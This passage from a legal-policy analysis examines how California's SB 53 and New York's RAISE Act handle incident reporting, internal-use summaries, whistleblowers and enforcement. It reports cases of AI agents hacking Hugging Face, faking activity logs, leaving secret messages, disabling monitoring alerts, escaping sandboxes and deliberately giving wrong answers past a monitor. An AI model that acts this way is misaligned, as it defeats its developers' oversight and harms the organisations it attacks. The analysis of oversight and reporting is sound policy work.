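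Secrecy also keeps the summaries from the people most likely to notice a weak argument. Neither office has to review the summaries it receives, and the outside scientists helping New York can study only what companies disclose publicly. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for transparency reports by pointing out that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison applies at least as well to internal assessments, because outsiders can't test the models being assessed.

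Apollo's agreement with OpenAI suggests a compromise that a state could adapt for a public version of each summary. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects frank conversations but also gives the company some control over them. In the meantime, the exemptions from public-records requests don't stop a company from publishing its own summary.

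California may soon ask for more information about internal use. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could compare that figure from one quarter to the next, which they can't do with a word like "low". The panel also wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), so the state would no longer depend only on companies' own accounts of their unreleased models.

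Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make broadly similar recommendations in the Carnegie report published eight days earlier. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. They describe SB 53 as a way for government to verify what companies claim about risk. Verifying claims about internal use would require an addition to the law, because neither state's act expressly gives the office that receives a summary the right to see the assessment it summarizes. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

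## Which incidents must be reported, and would those of 2026 count?

Both laws require frontier developers to tell the state about *critical safety incidents*, most kinds of which involve death or injury. AI models broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, but there are no reports of physical injuries, so developers probably did not have to report most of these break-ins to California. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closest to counting, because one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, does not require an injury.

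### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature and the New York State Senate adopted the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- weight theft or tampering, in which someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- catastrophic harm, which the laws describe as harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
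- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois's law, SB 315, uses an identical definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

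Under the categories for weight theft and loss of control, a developer has to report an incident only if it injures someone. One minor injury is enough, but property damage doesn't count, however large. If a model running a laboratory robot ignores a command to stop and breaks a technician's finger, the developer probably has to report it. If the same model escapes and destroys $500 million of another company's data without hurting anyone, the developer doesn't have to report a loss of control. The theft of a model's weights isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to an injury, which might happen months later and in another country.

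News reports sometimes describe these rules imprecisely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that companies generally have to report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", but property damage alone does not make an incident reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and omits those involving deception.

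SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition, under which theft of model weights counts if it damages property. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter covers and does not add to what a company must report.

### How much harm is "catastrophic"?

If a customer follows a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and kills 12 people, the developer might not have to report it. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model followed its user's instructions, so the incident could only qualify as catastrophic harm, and it is unclear whether 12 deaths are enough for that.

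On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the level in the laws' definition, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena seem to read the definition this way, since they give those figures as the top of the range of harm that the laws require.

On the looser reading, the risk materialises when the danger starts to come true, even if the damage is smaller than it could have been. The nerve agent might have killed hundreds, so the 12 deaths would count. A client alert published by National Law Review paraphrases the law as covering "any harm" from a catastrophic risk that materialises, but does not argue for that reading.

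The purpose of the laws supports the looser reading. Legislators in both states wrote that they wanted authorities to learn promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", and California's act is to be read liberally. Arnold and Llerena argue that the government would learn little new from a law that only requires reports of mass deaths or massive damage. This slightly overstates the case, because officials might know about 60 deaths without knowing that a model had contributed to them.

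The wording favours the stricter reading. Legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted a low threshold, as with theft of model weights and loss of control. Company lawyers will probably rely on that difference in wording, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A cautious developer could report the 12 deaths anyway, since a report requires very little information.

### What counts as deception?

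Deception is the only kind of incident that does not require actual harm, but it has to meet several conditions at once.

The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, and it must be trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena describe a case, reported by METR, in which a model was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. That was deceptive, but the model seems to have been faking its work rather than evading supervision.

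The deception must also take place outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition can be hard to apply when a model does more than a tester asks. KQED describes an experiment in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed environment and get a message out. Mythos did both, then got onto the open internet, which it had not been asked to do. If a model deceived its developer during the unrequested part of such an experiment, the company could argue that the test was still under way. The state could reply that nobody had designed the test to elicit that behaviour.

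Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and neither law specifies a baseline. A company could compare the model with its predecessor, with competitors' models, or with the company's own earlier estimate of the model's risk. Under the last option, the company would file a report when a model turned out to be more dangerous than it had thought, which is probably when officials would most want one.

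A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that deceives its developer halfway through its first training run may not be a frontier model yet, so the deception might not have to be reported.

An event that meets every condition will still go unreported if the developer doesn't notice it. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that a monitor can miss most of the wrong answers a model gives on purpose. If a model hid its behaviour that well in ordinary use, the developer might never know it had anything to report.

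### How legislators narrowed the list

SB 53 originally covered more incidents. The table compares the final law with the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Any unauthorised access, modification or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
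| Catastrophic harm | Based on a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Based on a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

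By September, legislators had limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its staff listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Legislators did broaden the definition of catastrophic risk in one way, by halving the number of casualties it requires. But they also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of smaller attacks can no longer be combined to reach the threshold.

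The change to the rule on weight theft probably matters most for prevention. Under the July text, California would have learned that someone had stolen a dangerous model while there might still be time to stop the thief from using it, but the final law lets the developer wait to report the theft until the thief has hurt someone.

### When does the clock start?

In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. It is unclear whether the 15 days start when the developer discovers what happened or when it realises that the event meets the definition. Suppose an engineer finds on 1 March 2027 that a model has falsified its activity logs, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. The report would be due on 16 March under the first reading and 4 April under the second.

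New York's deadline is 72 hours, and its wording deals with part of this problem. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two counts, since otherwise a company could delay its report until its lawyers had finished reviewing the incident. If the engineer's discovery was enough for a reasonable belief, the report would be due on 4 March.

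Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, but a developer might argue that it had not discovered an incident until someone who understood its importance learned of it.

A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and deception is the only kind that can trigger it before anyone suffers harm. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its model and plan to use it to attack a hospital tomorrow, neither law requires a warning, because nobody has been hurt and the theft is therefore not yet an incident. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

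### What does a report contain?

New York requires the same four items as California: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could cover these in a few sentences. It doesn't have to identify the model, name the victims, or explain how it found and responded to the problem. If it learns more after filing, it "may" send an amended report, but neither law requires one.

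According to Arnold and Llerena, a report of this kind would leave open how long the company took to notice the incident and how long to stop it, whether it had seen similar events before, when it alerted the victims, and whether any of the harm is still going on. They recommend giving agencies the power to set the contents of reports and to investigate. Of the two state offices, only New York's can already ask for more, through its rulemaking power.

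### Can a developer report to the federal government instead?

A developer may follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's once the state office has designated the federal rule. That rule must be about as strict as the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to the state.

A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates state law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to rely on it.

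In that case, only New York requires a copy of each incident report, so Cal OES would have to ask the federal agency for a copy or do without.

A federal rule might also qualify in one state and not the other. If Congress gave developers ten days to report the same kinds of incident, California could treat that as stricter than its own 15-day deadline, but New York would find it hard to call it substantially equivalent to its 72-hour deadline.

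Neither state appears to have designated a federal rule, and in early December 2026 there was no comprehensive federal AI law to designate. The option to designate one appears in the September 2025 analysis of SB 53, but not among the incident rules in the July analysis. Between the two, OpenAI sent Governor Newsom a letter. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) raised the use of international frameworks as well as federal ones. SB 53 recognises only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

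### Would the incidents of 2026 count?

The table covers four incidents from the first year of SB 53. New York's act was not yet in force, but it uses the same definition, so the answers would probably have been the same.

| Incident | When it happened | Known harm | Who disclosed it, and when | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Access to a production database; no known injuries | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Cal OES said no, but deception is arguable |
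| An unreleased OpenAI model posted on GitHub against instructions | By 20 July | No known injuries | OpenAI on 20 July | Probably not |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | Unauthorised access; code from one model ran on 15 systems; no known injuries | Anthropic on 30 July | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website | May | Loss of control of the site; no known injuries | Reuters in early September | Probably not |

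#### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit three of the four kinds of incident. There is no sign that anyone stole OpenAI's weights. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but there were no known injuries. The damage was also far below the catastrophic threshold. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

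The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that they might have, but public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Pho's summary of the findings for Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI used those logs for monitoring, faking them would be strong evidence of deception.

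The attack began during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure how well its models could hack within a closed environment. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes OpenAI's kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading is closer to the text.

The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident "quite attenuated" from a future event that might cause mass injury or damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the potential consequences of its actions. However, hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. A state could argue that a similar attack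 on a hospital network or a power company might reach the threshold. That argument seems reasonable, but a court could easily reject it because the actual damage was limited.

California decided, at least at first, that the attack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the secret messages and faked logs. Cal OES does not appear to have announced a new decision since. In a later statement, a spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

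The bill's July 2025 text would have made the case for reporting much stronger. Deception would have counted without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk, so faked logs might have been enough. Loss of control would also have counted if it caused financial loss or property damage, which might have covered Hugging Face's losses. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he thought the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

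If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Counting from that date, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its act had been in force. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before either deadline.

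But OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The published evidence doesn't show whether the activity in May already met the deception test. If it did, the 15 days would have run out long before July.

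#### The other three incidents

Anthropic's incidents are harder to fit into the definition. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models may have reached real targets because of a setup mistake, not because they deceived Anthropic. If so, the break-ins would not meet the deception test, however serious they were for the victims.

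In the GitHub case, a model escaped its test environment and disobeyed an instruction to keep its results private. That shows a failure of control but not necessarily deception, since a model can break a rule openly. An official would need to know whether the model had hidden its actions from OpenAI and whether those actions revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The German case shows how long an incident can stay unknown when no report is due. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to the hijacking about four months after it happened, and OpenAI had not disclosed it before then. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover the hijacking. That conclusion is plausible but hard to check, because so little information about what the agents did is public.

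### Did anyone report these incidents to Cal OES?

It is not publicly known whether any developer reported one of these incidents to Cal OES. Snow said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, but a developer could still have reported it voluntarily. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but that does not show whether Cal OES was one of them.

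Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. A victim may know about an attack before the developer does. But Hugging Face would have struggled to explain why the attack was a critical safety incident, because whether there was deception depends on what happened between the agents and OpenAI.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so the public won't learn even the total number until the state's first annual report.

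A company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not revealed any similar escapes, but that this didn't mean none had occurred. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no similar duty of public disclosure applies to the developer whose model did the hacking.

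### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California on LinkedIn to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes two main changes. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop the model from getting around internal controls.

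OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover the GitHub posting, because the model published OpenAI's own results. It also might not cover the hijacked website, unless the agents could have reached confidential information there.

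It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report what its monitoring found. A duty to monitor would help OpenAI notice a problem sooner, but Cal OES would learn nothing more unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident or added a separate duty to report. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a more direct requirement, that AI companies disclose hacks by their agents.

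Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, welcomed OpenAI's request because policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before release. But he found OpenAI's description of its support for the law "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find it harder to afford the staff and monitoring technology. He also accepted that the duties may be necessary. Whether they would burden smaller competitors depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If it applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt.

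Newsom's office and a spokesperson for Wiener did not respond to Politico's questions about the proposal, The Next Web reports. The legislative session was about to end, and no amendment appears to have passed in time. In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

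Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change to the reporting rules. They would require companies to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, as well as events that reveal unexpected dangerous abilities or failures of security. They would allow more time than current laws do for most incidents. When a company is still dealing with an emergency, it could send a brief notice first and a full account later.

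A broader rule would bring in more minor events, and Cal OES would have to sort them from the urgent ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat that sorting as a choice California still has to make, but they conclude that the state must ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports that conclusion, because California's officials had already decided that no report was due when METR published the evidence most relevant to the deception test.

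## How would a state find out that a filing is false or missing?

Companies write every document they produce under the two laws about themselves. Cal OES and the DFS office don't automatically see the evidence behind these documents, and neither act lets them visit a company to check. If a company leaves something out, officials will probably hear about it from someone else, such as an employee, a victim or a journalist. How likely they are to hear about it depends on the document.

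| Problem | Who might notice | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing framework or transparency report | Anyone who looks at the company's website | Outsiders may not know that the law covers the company or the model |
| False statement in a published document | Staff, outside testers, sometimes customers | Vague wording is hard to prove false |
| Missing internal-use summary | The state office | The company may simply have made no assessment |
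| Misleading internal-use summary | Staff who know the facts | They may never see the summary |
| Missing incident report | Staff and victims | They may not know whether a report was due, or whether the company sent one |

Even a missing framework is hard to spot. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only one publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026, OpenAI. That count was probably too low, since Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with SB 53. If specialists can't tell from public information who is covered, Cal OES may not know whose filings to look for.

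### What can employees report, and to whom?

SB 53 has a chapter on whistleblowers, which protects *covered employees*. The California Legislature defined them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer of any size may not punish a covered employee for reporting either of two things, or use a contract to prevent the report:

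- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has broken SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and statements.

Covered employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so they are still protected if they make an honest and sensible mistake. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Covered employees may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

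Cal OES is not on that list, although companies send it their incident reports and internal-use summaries. Journalists are not on it either, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

#### Other staff

An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects all employees, in every industry, when they report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. SB 53 leaves this protection in place, and it now also covers reports of suspected SB 53 violations. If an accountant at a large frontier developer learns that the company has hidden a critical safety incident, she is protected if she tells Cal OES or the attorney general, even though her job has nothing to do with safety.

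The definition of a covered employee therefore matters less for false or missing filings than for dangers that involve no violation. Suppose a product engineer believes a new model could help someone release a nerve agent, but the company has complied fully with SB 53. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him, because he has no violation to report. SB 53 protects him only if he is a covered employee.

Staff may also have trouble recognising a false filing. In the invented example of a company whose agents ran unmonitored for nine days, an engineer might know about the failure but be unable to see the confidential summary sent to Cal OES, which would not know about the failure. The engineer could report what she saw, but she would be guessing that the company had left it out of the summary, and a court might decide that a guess is not "reasonable cause". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that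 companies have an incentive to tell staff when they have reported an incident, because staff who don't know may go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

#### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must also have an internal process for covered employees to raise these concerns anonymously. Every month, it must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. For example, if a tester reports that the chief executive ordered staff to delete a bad result, the company doesn't have to show that report to the chief executive.

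The California Legislature did not specify who runs the reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the company's own lawyers could run it, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. It adds that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, which would be easier if only a few people were allowed to use the channel.

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported suspicion might therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company learns who they are and fires them.

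#### If the company retaliates

Suppose a covered employee tells the attorney general in March that a transparency report is false, and is dismissed in May. In court, she must show that her complaint was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The company's standard of proof is higher than hers, which matters because it holds most of the records about its reasons.

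A covered employee who sues the company can also ask for a temporary order against it while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which examined an earlier version of the bill, praised the burden of proof and these temporary orders.

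Commentators disagree about whether a whistleblower who suffers retaliation could recover damages. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), covered employees can sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects lawsuits over which remedies are available. SB 53's whistleblower chapter mentions only court orders and attorney's fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so Greenberg Traurig's reading is plausible.

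The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Retaliation is not among the violations that carry SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

### Is the protection too narrow?

Critics say SB 53's whistleblower protections cover too few people. The July 2025 version of the bill covered both employees and contractors (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press also calls the final definition of a covered employee "quite narrow".

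The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, although a court may have to decide. A narrow reading of the definition of a covered employee might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. But the whistleblower chapter counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security arguably helps to address that risk. The institute also sees an advantage in limiting who is covered, because the people closest to the risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

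The company will often be the first to interpret the definition of a covered employee. It has to notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. If it writes to them, it has to decide which employees are covered.

Excluding contractors is a more serious problem, because section 1102.5 does not cover them either. The roughly 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models without the usual weapons filters worked for outside vendors. Apollo's team inside OpenAI may learn more about unreleased models than most OpenAI employees, but SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. Some contractors might still qualify as employees, because California defines the term broadly, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in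 court that they do.

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions and does not require an anonymous reporting channel. New York's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap and is broader than California's in some ways. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. The danger can be to one person, which is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A contractor who reports a dangerous model may therefore be better protected in New York than in California. But most of the large developers are based in California, and their staff there would presumably rely on California's law.

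### What can outsiders find?

Outsiders can compare what a company has published with what it does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

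OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

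The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's explanation is weak if the framework, read naturally, required the safeguards for every model with a High cybersecurity rating. In that case, the statement in the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, and OpenAI would have had to follow the old rule until it changed the framework itself. But if the wording allowed both readings, a court might hesitate to penalise the company for choosing the easier one.

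No court has decided the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action on the claim since then. Nolan does not report that the group filed a formal complaint with the state.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing the framework with the safety report, because both were public. Nobody outside the company and Cal OES can check an internal-use summary this way.

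Victims and journalists can reveal incidents that a company has not disclosed, as Reuters did with the hijacked German website. State officials also rely on such reports. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. The letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

### What can investigators find?

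California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand information that SB 53 does not require companies to file. He announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

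The lawsuit shows that investigators can learn much more than the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

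Most of these events were probably not reportable, because a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it injures someone. The difference therefore does not mean that OpenAI left more than 50 required incident reports unfiled. OpenAI may have mentioned some of these events in its internal-use summaries, but the public can't check.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If this behaviour met every condition for deception, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES. It is not publicly known whether it did.

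Even a subpoena has not given the state all the information it sought. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the scope of the problem is unclear because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's "detailed questions". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. It also said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

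News accounts of the lawsuit describe two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and do not mention SB 53's penalties. Those claims may fit the case better than SB 53 does. California's Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements whether or not they concern a catastrophic risk, and Bonta is asking for orders that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks the law's transparency rules.

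The fines Bonta is seeking are small, at $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The orders and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI much more.

### What happens if a filing is false?

Both acts forbid a frontier developer of any size to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban presumably covers the confidential summaries too, since it is not limited to public statements.

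A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company writes that its monitors catch nearly every attempt at sabotage, and better tests later show that they miss half. If the company had tested the monitors carefully, the exception probably applies. If a manager sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the monitors, the company made the claim in good faith, but it may not have been reasonable.

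The exception applies only to statements, not to breaches of a framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception might excuse its statement that it was complying with SB 53, but it would not excuse a failure to apply the required safeguards.

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Large frontier developers can be penalized for false statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that lies about its model breaks both acts but faces no civil penalty under either, although other laws on deception might apply.

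Neither act defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a company assesses its internal models in every quarter of 2027 but sends no summaries to either state. If courts counted each missing summary as one violation, the company would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, the $14 million total would be almost 3% of a year's revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $14 million in less than two hours.

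A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company from hiding something that could delay a major release. The publicity and other lawsuits that might follow are probably greater threats, but both depend on someone discovering the omission.

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and New York cannot yet seek penalties under the RAISE Act. Bonta's office has been preparing for more technical cases. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

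### Why not simply inspect the companies?

Neither act provides for routine audits or inspections. Under both, a company can refuse to show an official the evidence behind a filing unless the state has some other legal power to demand it, such as a subpoena. Any extra reports that New York's office required by regulation would still be the companies' own accounts.

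## How much of a laboratory's activity do the filings reveal?

A state official who read every filing from a private AI laboratory would know who owns it, which models it has released, and what it has chosen to write about their risks. The official might still not know how many AI agents were working inside the company, what they were doing, or who was giving them orders. Both laws let the company decide whether to disclose most of this. That is a particular problem if the company's leaders are misusing a model, because they can also influence the filings.

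### Which activities must a company disclose?

The table covers nine things a state might want to know about a large frontier developer. "Required" means a law obliges the developer to provide the information. "Possible" means a required document might well contain it, but the developer could leave it out and still comply. "Absent" means no required document covers it.

| Activity | Status | Where it could appear |
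|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Absent | Nowhere. A first disclosure statement in New York shows only that the company develops or runs frontier models |
| Computing power used | Absent | Nowhere, although both laws use it to decide which models they cover |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Possible | Internal-use summary, if the company has assessed the model |
| Number of agents at work | Possible | Internal-use summary |
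| Share of AI research done by AI | Possible | Internal-use summary |
| Who may use the strongest model, and for what | Required in general terms on release; possible before | Transparency report on release; framework or internal-use summary before |
| Changes to a model's instructions or loyalties | Possible | Transparency report, if the change substantially modifies a released model; otherwise internal-use summary |
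| Government contracts | Absent | Nowhere. A transparency report gives a model's intended uses but not its customers |
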